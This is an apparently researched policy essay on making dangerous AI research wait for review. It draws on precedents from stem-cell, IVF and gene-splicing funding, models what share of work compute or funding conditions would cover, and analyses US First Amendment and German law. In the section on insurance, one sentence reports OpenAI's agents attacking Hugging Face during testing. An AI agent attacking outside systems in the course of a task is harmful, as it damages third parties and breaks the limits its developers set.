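| Routine approval | Nearly every project passes without changes | Researchers no longer propose the dangerous projects |
| Backlog | The oldest undecided case gets older each year | A few unusually difficult proposals |
| Unclear approval | Several teams start too early and give the same reason | Deliberate evasion |
| Conflicts of interest | Members with company ties approve more of that company's projects | Those members understand the projects better |
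| Political selection | Votes change sharply after new appointments, while the criteria stay the same | New evidence about the danger |

The approval rate alone is not enough to judge a review panel. In its first year, Stanford's panel eventually supported all 41 projects, but it first sent 16 back and obtained new commitments from several teams. A panel that approved every project without sending any back would deserve more suspicion.

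Test cases would give better evidence. Bernstein and colleagues suggest studying whether different groups of panel members raise the same concerns about the same proposal. A body could also secretly add a few invented proposals to the queue each year, some clearly dangerous and some harmless, and count how many its screeners and reviewers judge correctly. This would take 40 expert hours for each invented proposal that reached full review, but it would replace assumed error rates, such as the 90% and 5% in the screening example, with measured ones.

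## Who falls outside the condition and how to reach them

Reviewers can't stop a project if its team doesn't need their approval. Some teams fall outside the condition from the start because they have their own money or computers. Others leave it later by finding a new funder or a partner abroad. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from biology, where the US government has withheld money from whole fields and researchers have counted the papers that appeared anyway.

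### IVF research without federal money

Private clinics carried on the IVF research that the US government would not fund in the 1980s, and the government lost influence over the field. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, wrote in 1988 that the funding block had eliminated "the most direct line of authority" over embryo research and infertility treatment (quoted in Cook-Deegan). Officials could not attach safety or ethical conditions to grants they did not make, and Cook-Deegan adds that they could not even monitor the work.

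Lawmakers had expected private research to continue and wanted only to keep public money out of it, so by their standard the block worked. Cook-Deegan knew of one possible breach, by Mark Hughes, whose research overlapped with projects that the government's genome centre had funded. Hughes lost his federal funding, although officials did not disclose whether he had used it for forbidden work. A government that wanted to stop dangerous AI research altogether would fail if it left private labs free to continue, as this block left private clinics.

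### The 2001 limits on stem-cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, but obtaining them usually means destroying an embryo. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to cell lines (self-renewing cultures) that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but those who also had federal grants for the approved lines had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories. Most of the older lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them less useful for developing treatments. The policy lasted until March 2009.

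Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect from citations. They took 16 important stem-cell papers published before the policy and counted how many later papers cited them each year, with separate counts for papers led from the United States and papers led from elsewhere. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells.

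The comparison asks whether American stem-cell research grew as fast as foreign research did, after allowing for any general difference between the two. In simplified form, it is

(US growth ÷ foreign growth in stem cells) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth in RNA interference).

Suppose, using invented figures, that foreign citations of the stem-cell papers quadrupled while American ones grew 2.5-fold, and that foreign and American citations of the RNA interference papers both quadrupled. American stem-cell research would then be 37.5% below the expected level, because (2.5 ÷ 4) ÷ (4 ÷ 4) = 0.625. The full statistical model also adjusted for differences between papers, their ages and the calendar year.

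The study found that US output was 35–40% below the expected level after the policy. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, and papers with foreign co-authors were less affected than purely American ones. Harvard and other leading institutions had raised money from private donors. State governments were slower. New Jersey was the first to pay for research projects, in December 2005, so state money cannot explain the start of the recovery.

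A second study found no significant overall loss across the decade. For *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) collected 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and recorded where their authors worked. The US share was 34%, the same as in RNA interference and higher than the 29% for other stem cells in the same period. The test is indirect because it assumes the US share would otherwise have been similar in all three fields.

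Research also moved within the country. Output rose sharply from about 2007 in the states that had started funding the research early, and fell in the states that never funded it. California produced 30% of the American papers. Vakili and colleagues say states provided $250 million in 2007, but Furman and colleagues report that only a limited part of the approved money had become research grants by then.

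The policy most clearly affected the work it targeted, the creation of new cell lines. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho, 2014) sorted 993 papers by subject and compared three periods.

| US share of papers | 1998–2001 | 2002–2005 | 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human embryonic stem-cell research | 22.2% | 29.7% | 30.8% |
| RNA interference | 47.4% | 39.4% | 34.4% |

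The American share of papers on creating new lines fell from 25% in the first period to 13.9% in the second, even as the overall American share rose. It must then have recovered, because it averaged 24% over all 11 years. These percentages are based on small numbers, since only 94 of the papers dealt with creating new lines.

The studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. Citations of the founding papers show whether scientists built on a particular discovery, while counts of stem-cell papers also include newer approaches. Löser, Schirm and colleagues (2010) counted only papers that reported experiments with the cells in *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research*, and credited American groups with 41.1% of them. Together, the results suggest that the funding limits slowed American research for two or three years, and affected the forbidden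 work and universities that could not easily replace federal money more.

### Movement between countries

Almost 30% of the American stem-cell papers that Vakili and colleagues studied had foreign co-authors. American researchers worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in more restrictive countries. In the two comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5. Scientists in China, India and Brazil also told another researcher that American reluctance gave their countries an opportunity. A restriction in one country can therefore encourage other countries to invest in the same research.

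National rules had a stronger effect where they restricted the research itself. Ten countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as constrained, usually because they made some or all of the research illegal, produced 11% of the papers on these stem cells but 28% of those on other stem cells. Japan's inclusion is debatable, since Moon and Cho group it with the permissive countries, but the gap remains without it, with shares of about 7% and 19%. Countries with stricter laws may also have had less public support for the research, which could have reduced their output even without the laws.

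Rough estimates suggest that an American review condition on AI research would have less time to work than the stem-cell policy did. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty on superintelligence, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

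### Why private laboratories followed the gene-splicing rules

Displacement is not inevitable. NIH's rules on gene splicing applied only to institutions that took its money, but Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed them voluntarily. He knew of only two violations, both by researchers at universities that the rules covered. Violations in private laboratories would have been harder to discover, so the true number may be higher.

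Scientists had several reasons to comply. At first, many thought that altered bacteria might be dangerous. Later they understood that a breach could damage public trust and threaten the whole field. Over a few years, members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, and several local governments, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed their own moratoria. A company that ignored the rules would have strengthened the case for a law.

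The rules also let most research continue, and officials relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. Private clinics had no similar reason to respect the IVF block, which offered them no way to get approval and rested on moral beliefs that many did not share. AI companies might voluntarily accept a review that called for better security or cut the riskiest part of a project, but they would be less likely to accept one that permanently closed a profitable line of research.

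### Who does frontier AI research

Companies now produce nearly all the leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), part of its annual AI Index, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), universities made one, companies and universities made five together, and other organisations made two. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

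The United States produced 50 notable models, China 30 and South Korea 5. Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, so the totals are approximate, but the ratio is almost the same. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, chooses which models the index counts as notable. Its list leaves out research that never leads to a well-known model, and universities probably do a larger share of that research. China leads in the number of AI papers and in citations.

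Private investors pay for most of the American work. Quartz, reporting on the same index, puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure excludes government funds, which have invested an estimated $184 billion in the country's AI firms since 2000. China's government could therefore attach a review condition to its investments.

Fewer organizations control large amounts of computing power than conduct research. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The world total was equivalent to about 17.1 million H100 processors, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* puts OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100s, roughly a tenth of that total. A condition on large-scale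 computing would need only a few owners to cooperate, though some of them also develop frontier models.

### Estimating how much research a condition covers

A simple formula estimates how much dangerous research a review condition would block. For each group of researchers, let *s* be its share of the work, *d* the chance that a project depends on the resource, and *r* the chance that review refuses or deters it. The total is

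coverage = Σ *s* × *d* × *r*.

The values below are illustrative. The large developers' share is lower than industry's share of notable models because some dangerous research is done on a smaller scale. The computing column assumes that the condition applies to all large-scale computing, including machines that developers own.

| Group | Share of the work | Dependence on public funding | Dependence on large-scale computing |
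|---|---|---|---|
| Public laboratories | 15% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Large developers | 75% | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Others | 10% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If review refuses or deters 90% of the projects that depend on the resource, a condition on public funding blocks about 16% of the work:

0.9 × (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.2) ≈ 0.16.

A condition on large-scale computing blocks about 70%:

0.9 × (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.3) ≈ 0.70.

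A stricter grant committee could not close this gap. Even if every project outside the large developers depended entirely on public money, the funding condition would block only 26% of the work. The result for computing also depends mainly on the large developers.

| Change to the computing estimate | Work blocked |
|---|---|
| No change | 70% |
| The "others" group never needs large-scale computing | 68% |
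| Public laboratories never need it | 63% |
| Large developers' dependence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 43% |
| Review stops half of dependent projects in every group, not 90% | 39% |
| Review stops only 30% of large developers' dependent projects | 30% |

The assumed share of large developers' work that depends on large-scale computing, 90%, may be too high, because many of the algorithmic innovations Scher discusses needed little of it. The formula multiplies this share by the chance of refusal, so the chance of refusal matters just as much for this group. A 90% chance of refusal is plausible if the reviewers are an independent body instructed to block a whole category of research, but much less plausible if they are the company's own managers.

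The formula covers a single moment and gives every project equal weight. Researchers who lost federal stem-cell money found other sources within a few years. AI developers would also look for substitutes, which would lower *d* over time. The remaining 30% could include the most dangerous project. Coverage is therefore useful for comparing two conditions, but it does not measure how much safer either would make people.

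### Contracts, insurance and cloud services

The large developers matter most, and their cloud providers could require them to get approval. These providers are the closest private equivalent to a public computing centre. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. A provider could refuse to start a training run above a certain size until the customer showed that a review body had approved it. The review would cover the research itself, because the customer would need approval before the model existed.

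Providers have little reason to enforce the rule alone, because they would lose valuable customers to competitors and several have invested in the developers they supply. Google and Meta also train models on their own machines, so they would be enforcing the rule against themselves. A law or a joint agreement would probably have to bind all the main providers, with someone outside the companies checking the largest owners.

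Governments could use their purchasing contracts in a similar way. A contract could require the supplier to submit all its dangerous capability research for review, just as NIH's gene-splicing rules cover an institution's privately funded work. This would go further than ordinary procurement terms, which normally cover only the released product being bought. However, a government that wanted the capability for its own armed forces or intelligence agencies would have a reason to grant exceptions.

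Insurers mostly deal with harm to customers and other people, so they too would usually look at products. But research can cause such harm before a product is released, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. An insurer could refuse to cover damage from a training run or test done without independent review. This would encourage developers to seek review of work that could cause ordinary accidents. It would have less effect on catastrophic risks, because the damage could exceed what any insurer could pay, and a wealthy company could go without cover.

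### Auditors and the White House accord

An outside auditor can examine research or products, depending on the contract. Reviewing only the finished model is too late to prevent its creation, so the auditor needs access to training plans and internal tests to be able to warn the company's board before a dangerous run begins. Even then, the company can ignore the warning unless it needs the auditor's approval to continue.

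Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The controls could apply to research as well as products, but the reported terms do not require a company to wait for an outsider's decision before starting a training run. The accord is voluntary, so a company can leave without legal penalty.

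It could still become the basis for a review condition, because the signatories include several of the largest developers and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI processors. The signatories could agree not to start certain kinds of training without the external auditor's approval, and Nvidia could agree not to supply companies that did. Developers would then need the auditor's approval, which it could withhold. The companies would first have to give the auditor that power, and competition law might limit what they could agree among themselves.

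### State and European laws

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with outside checks on AI. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules for those who enrolled, but did not require anyone to review research. SB 813 originally proposed that the state authorise private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. It was aimed mainly at products, though a certifier could have asked how a company developed its model.

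Illinois SB 315 raises the same question of timing. A state can require a developer to publish safety plans, report incidents or hire an auditor without making any project wait for approval. These duties may expose dangerous research and make executives more cautious. To create a review condition, the law would also have to bar certain training from starting, or from continuing past a set point, until a named body approved it.

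The European Union has stronger powers, but they also centre on the market. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. From August 2026, the Commission can demand information, evaluate models, order restrictions or withdrawal from the market, and fine developers.

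These powers can affect research indirectly, because a company that wants to sell a model in Europe has to plan for the tests while developing it. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a developer does not need the Commission's approval to begin training. A developer could also build a dangerous model for its own use and never offer it to European customers, although some internal uses may still bring a model under the Act.

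### An international agreement

A treaty could cover research before release and prevent developers from avoiding review by moving to another member country, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would. The draft limits training and research, and would also forbid anyone to keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many companies and universities as well as the largest developers.

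The proposal depends on the United States and China agreeing to lead it. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure such as sanctions. They accept that the political will does not yet exist. Governments could instead adopt a narrower agreement that only required review of biological, cyber and self-improvement projects and left other AI research alone.

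Members would need a way to verify that others were complying. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including inspections, interviews with researchers, protected channels for whistleblowers, and auditors who work inside companies. Several have precedents. The US nuclear regulator, for example, has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Other methods still need development, and some could seriously invade researchers' privacy.

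Large training projects are easier to find because they need many specialised processors, while small experiments leave much less evidence. But Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which would make monitoring easier. That advantage would shrink if AI systems took over most of the research, because copying a system is far easier than training an expert.

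## Legal limits and the case against bans by review

A government that extends a review condition to privately funded work is more likely to be challenged in court. In the United States, the main constraint is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including scientific publication. It doesn't entitle anyone to a grant, so the courts have had to distinguish conditions that define what public money pays for from conditions that use the money to control what people say elsewhere.

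### Conditions attached to public money

In 1988 HHS issued new rules for the family planning projects it funded. Project staff could not advise patients about abortion or refer them for one, and clinics had to keep any abortion work physically and financially separate. The Supreme Court upheld the rules by 5 votes to 4 in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). The majority held that a government that funds a programme is "entitled to define the limits of that program". Clinics could still do everything the rules excluded if they used other money and a separate programme.

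The majority contrasted this with a law the Court had struck down in 1984, which barred public broadcasters with federal grants from airing editorials. Under that law, a station that got only 1% of its income from the government could not air editorials even with private money. The law applied to the recipient as a whole, while the clinic rules applied only to the funded project.

Four months later, a federal trial judge applied this distinction to research. NIH had planned a five-year study of an artificial heart device that would pay each of two institutions about $1.5 million. The contract required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the government's contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a claim, which the officer had another 60 days to decide. Stanford University refused the clause, so NIH gave the contract to St. Louis University.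 Greene (1991), in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan*, ordered the government to award it to Stanford without the clause.

Judge Greene gave two reasons. First, the clause restricted the researchers even when they spoke on their own time or with someone else's funding. Second, *Rust* had made an exception for universities, where conditions on speech must not be vague or too broad, and this clause covered findings that "could create erroneous conclusions which might threaten public health or safety". Greene asked who would decide that a conclusion was wrong and how likely the threat had to be. He thought a careful researcher would publish nothing without permission.

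His second reason is more convincing than the first. The clause covered findings from the funded project, so another judge might have treated it as a limit on that project. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and in 1998 the Supreme Court accepted vague "decency" standards for choosing which artists to fund. A vague test is therefore safer for selecting projects than for approving their results.

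The Supreme Court set a clearer limit in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had required organisations that received federal money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of them worked with sex workers and wanted to stay neutral. The Court struck down the requirement by 6 votes to 2. Congress could refuse to pay for campaigns to legalise prostitution, but it could not make a recipient adopt the government's opinion as its own, because an organisation can't hold a belief only while it is spending federal money. In 2020 the Court ruled that the groups' legally separate foreign affiliates did not have this protection, which gives US funders more freedom to set conditions abroad.

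The government cannot always restrict speech within a programme it funds. In *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped federally funded legal aid organisations from challenging existing welfare law, according to MTSU's *Government Funding and Free Speech*.

In August 2025, the Supreme Court let NIH keep withholding about $783 million in grants it had cancelled, many of them for research related to diversity or gender. A 5 to 4 majority thought claims for the money probably belonged in the court that handles contract claims against the government. A different majority left in place a ruling against the policy behind the cancellations. A researcher may therefore successfully challenge a policy in one court and still have to sue in another for the grant money.

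In September, a federal judge in Boston held that the administration had violated the First Amendment by cutting more than $2 billion in research funding to Harvard, partly in retaliation for the university refusing its demands. The government appealed. An AI review body could face the same challenge if it refused projects to punish a laboratory for its public opinions.

### Permission before publication

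A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that blocks publication in advance instead of penalising it afterwards. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a licensing system needs a short, fixed deadline and a prompt court decision, with the burden of proof on the censor. A rule that makes researchers wait indefinitely for a committee would fail this test if the rule applied to speech.

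Two cases about encryption tested how far this protection extends to computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. In 1996 a federal trial court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech, and then that the licensing rules were an invalid prior restraint. The government moved encryption to a different set of export rules, and in 1997 the court ruled against those too.

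In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed, 2 to 1. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, and although most decisions were due within 90 days, applications referred to the president had no deadline. Applicants had no meaningful way to challenge a refusal in court. The panel limited its decision to source code and did not say that all software was protected.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew its 1999 decision a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its regulations before those judges ruled, and a trial court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. The withdrawn decision is influential but does not bind other courts.

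Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The government said he could export a printed chapter containing code without a licence, but needed one for the electronic version. A trial court ruled for the government in 1998, but the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling in 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

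The Sixth Circuit did not strike down the export rules. It said courts should also consider what the code can do, and that national security could justify some restrictions if the government showed that the harm was real. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new, looser rules.

Neither case settled whether a trained AI model is speech. People can't read a model's weights the way they read source code, so Junger's argument applies less well to them. Also, neither case involved code that could help someone kill large numbers of people. The closest precedent is from 1979, when a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was valid.

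### What these cases mean for an AI review

Requiring review before a model is trained is easier to defend legally than requiring it before publication, because training is conduct rather than speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously let Congress withhold money from universities that excluded military recruiters, because Congress could have directly ordered them to admit recruiters. By the same reasoning, if a government could order every laboratory to have dangerous training runs reviewed, it could also make review a condition of its grants.

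| Condition | Closest ruling | Likely result in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| The grant does not pay for training models to carry out cyberattacks | *Rust* | Lawful |
| A university that takes the grant must have all such training reviewed, whoever pays | *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* | Probably lawful for training, doubtful for papers |
| Researchers need approval to publish the funded results | *Stanford v. Sullivan* | Doubtful, especially if the criteria are vague |
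| Grant holders must declare that they oppose self-improving AI | *Alliance for Open Society* | Unlawful |
| Anyone who posts code for a listed method needs a licence | Bernstein and Junger | Unsettled, with the government having to justify the rule |

The First Amendment binds public universities but not private foundations, journals or companies. A private conference can reject every paper on automated hacking, and a cloud provider can refuse to rent processors for such research, subject to contracts and competition law. But in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a regulator may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. If an official threatened a conference's sponsors to keep a paper out, the paper's authors could sue the official.

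German law protects research more explicitly than American law does. Article 5 of the constitution says research is free, so a scientist can object to a restriction on an experiment as well as on publication. The state can limit this freedom only to protect something else of constitutional importance, such as life or health. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetic engineering, including their effects on research, and said lawmakers could act while the science was uncertain. A review condition would therefore need a stronger justification in Germany than in the United States, but protecting people from a dangerous capability could provide it.

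### A ban that nobody signs

Lawful restrictions can still be bad policy. One objection to a ban by neglect is that no one is accountable for it. Voters know who supported a law that forbids research, but when officials block research by leaving a committee without members, applicants receive no decision to dispute, and the officials can say that they have banned nothing. According to Cook-Deegan, the presidential commission that inherited the Ethics Advisory Board's budget noted that such a de facto moratorium was a problem.

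The law offers a partial remedy, since US courts can order an agency to take a legally required step that it has unreasonably delayed. The old regulations called for at least one ethics board, so an IVF researcher in the 1980s might have had a case. But a court could only have ordered the department to appoint a board, not to award a grant, and few scientists would sue the department that funds their other work.

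A supporter of the ban could argue that a quiet administrative block avoids a public political fight. Congress argued openly about embryo research, and Cook-Deegan describes the result as poisonous. By 1996 the dispute was helping to hold up the annual spending bill for three government departments. This is a reason to avoid frequent votes in Congress, but it doesn't justify hiding who is responsible, since an official could sign a refusal without holding a national debate.

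### Political control and the 2026 grant rule

Another objection is that, once research needs approval, politicians will want to control who gives it. The United States had a dispute over this in 2026. On 29 May, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, proposed new rules for grants across the government. Mondaq's *A New Rulebook for Federal Grantmaking* (2026) lists the main changes. Senior political appointees would have to check that each discretionary grant advanced the president's priorities before an agency could issue it. The rules would also describe scientific peer review as only advisory and let agencies end grants that no longer fitted those priorities.

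This is itself a review condition. It is unrelated to danger but would use the same mechanism, since a designated person would have to approve before any money could move.

OMB's case rests on accountability. It said earlier policies had wasted public money and damaged trust in government, according to the Associated Press' *White House moves to give political appointees more power over federal grants* (2026). In R&D World's *White House proposes giving political appointees final say on grants*, a spokesperson said the change would also help agencies identify fraud and waste. The argument has some merit, because a panel of professors, unlike a president, can't be voted out.

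Jack Feldman, a neuroscientist at UCLA, replied that officials could approve or end research according to "broad political criteria that may change from one administration to the next". He was quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration seeks to limit federal funding that doesn't 'advance' presidential policies* (2026). Researchers also worried about delay. The proposal drew almost half a million responses, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

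Congress then passed a temporary spending law, signed on 2 September, that stopped OMB from finalising the rule, or a substantially similar one, until 11 December. The votes were 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

Later that month, the White House was reportedly considering an executive order that would let political appointees, including the heads of OMB and NIH, block NIH grants. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate's spending committee, objected that agencies should decide on grants without OMB. Within days the White House was reportedly backing away from the order (Akin, *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming*). Roll Call's *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking* (2026) reported that by 1 October senators from both parties were drafting longer-lasting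 protection for NIH.

The dispute was still open in early December. OMB was preparing for another temporary spending law that would run until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). A campaign page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warned that none of the proposed spending bills would continue the block on the rule.

The episode supports the objection because a government did try to make political approval a condition of research funding. It also weakens the objection because the government did not need an existing danger review as a pretext, so refusing to create an AI review body would not prevent such attempts. But if the rule took effect, appointees could stop a federally funded AI project even after a danger review had cleared it. Supporters of danger review would need a statute that limited the body to stated dangers and protected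 its members from dismissal.

The objections about accountability and political control also conflict. Making an elected official responsible for each refusal increases both accountability and political control, while leaving the decision to independent experts reduces both. One compromise is for elected officials to set the category of restricted research in public and for the experts to decide on individual projects.

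### Hamburger's objection to licensing

Philip Hamburger, a legal historian at Columbia University, objects to required permission even when reviewers are independent and competent. In *The New Censorship* (2004), he compares review boards for human-subjects research to the licensing of printing in seventeenth-century England. Printers needed official approval to publish, and he argues that the First Amendment was meant to rule out any such system.

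Hamburger's argument depends on how federal rules define research, which is systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Someone who interviews strangers out of curiosity needs no permission, but a scholar who asks the same questions to learn something general may need a board's approval. Hamburger concludes that the rules target the pursuit of knowledge, not any harm done in the interview. He also argues that the government cannot avoid the Constitution by using grants to get universities to run the licensing system. In later work he adds that the boards cause deaths by preventing or delaying medical studies, though nobody can easily count studies that never happened.

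Defenders of review boards usually answer the free speech objection by saying that most boards regulate conduct. Giving a patient an untested drug can kill, and a doctor's plan to publish the results does not make it speech. This argument is weaker for interviews and surveys, where researchers mostly talk to people. The US government partly accepted that point in 2017, when it revised its rules on human-subjects research to exclude oral history, journalism and historical scholarship.

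AI research falls between these examples. Much of it is writing code and reading results, but a training run can also produce a system that breaks into a hospital's network. A rule that covers teams who "train, modify or equip" a dangerous system regulates what they build. The draft superintelligence treaty would go further by stopping governments from supporting prohibited research through teaching or publishing. Hamburger's objection applies much more strongly to such a rule. A designer who takes the objection seriously would require review for making dangerous systems and leave theory, criticism and discussion alone.

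### Lost defensive work

Review also slows down people who are trying to prevent harm, while attackers avoid the delay by not applying for approval. Snuffle, for example, was a tool for protecting information. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding initially covered projects to develop mice that could be infected with MERS. Scientists wanted the mice for testing vaccines and treatments, and NIH later exempted some of this work.

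Supporters of review can fairly reply that exemptions fixed the problem, and that defensive research sometimes creates the danger it is meant to prevent. But an exemption granted after months of waiting still delays the defensive work by those months. The delay does the most harm when attackers already have the capability, because stopping the defenders then protects nobody, and the least when the defensive project would be the first to create the capability. A review body should therefore ask what attackers can already do before it makes a defensive project wait.

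### The argument from reversibility

The main argument for review over legal prohibition is that its mistakes are easier to correct. The RAC could have reopened germline review with an announcement. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime to alter the human germline, with up to five years in prison, so parliament would have to amend the law to allow it. Cook-Deegan adds that changing the law for one couple's treatment could expose a private family decision to the public.

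Later events weakened his argument. The RAC had chosen to keep its statement that it would "not at present" consider germline proposals, and 30 years later, in 2015, Francis Collins, then the NIH director, was still citing that statement. Later that year Congress barred the FDA from spending money to acknowledge applications for trials involving embryos with inheritable genetic changes. The law treats any such application as never received. Congress has repeatedly renewed this restriction, which also blocks trials of mitochondrial transfer, the treatment Cook-Deegan used to show the value of flexibility.

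Britain reopened the same field through legislation. In February 2015 Parliament approved regulations that allowed licensed clinics to use mitochondrial transfer, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births from the technique. The process was slow, but it was clear who was responsible for the decision, and clinics had clear permission. The formal ease of reversing a restriction therefore does not reliably show whether officials will reverse it.

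Reversibility also has a cost, because officials can lift a sound restriction as easily as a mistaken one. Let *p* be the chance that the restriction is a mistake, *D* the yearly cost of such a mistake and *T* the extra years it would take to repeal a statute. Let *q* be the extra chance that officials wrongly lift a sound restriction because it is easy to change, and *H* the harm that would follow. The flexible arrangement is better when

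*pDT* > (1 − *p*)*qH*.

With invented values of *p* = 0.3, *T* = 4 and *q* = 0.2, this holds only if *H* is less than about 8.6 times *D*. Mitochondrial transfer easily passes this test if Cook-Deegan was right that banning it protected nobody, but research that might help someone start a pandemic would probably fail. Flexibility therefore suits capabilities whose danger is uncertain and limited, while the most catastrophic ones may justify a statute that is hard to repeal.

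### Testing the safeguards

Written reasons, expiry dates and appeals each answer some of the objections but not others.

| Objection | Written reasons | Expiry date | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is accountable | Identify who refused, if the rule also requires reasons for not deciding | Makes someone renew the restriction | Helps if applicants can appeal against silence |
| Politicians take control | Make a change of criteria easier to spot | Gives each new government a chance to tighten or drop the rule | Helps if the minister does not choose the appeal body |
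| Licensing inquiry is censorship | Give a court something to check | Limits the restriction without removing the need for permission | An independent court answers the legal objection in part |
| Defensive work is lost | Don't recover lost time | Helps only later projects | Usually adds delay |

An expiry date does not ensure that a restriction will end. The restriction on embryo research in spending law lapses every year, but Congress has renewed it each time since first passing it in the mid-1990s. Lawmakers can keep it by copying a paragraph into a bill that the government needs to stay open. An expiry date would work better if renewal required a separate decision and published evidence that the danger remained.

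Officials can also choose which reasons to write down, as NIH may have done when it ended funding for fetal tissue research in 2026. A court or an outside panel would need the reviewers' votes and working papers to tell whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

None of the three safeguards helps defensive research much, because it needs a quick decision. A review body could promise an answer within a few days when a team wants to study an attack that is already in use. It could also let papers go ahead if it misses a short deadline, which fits US law on prior restraint. Training runs that might create a new dangerous capability would still have to wait for a decision.
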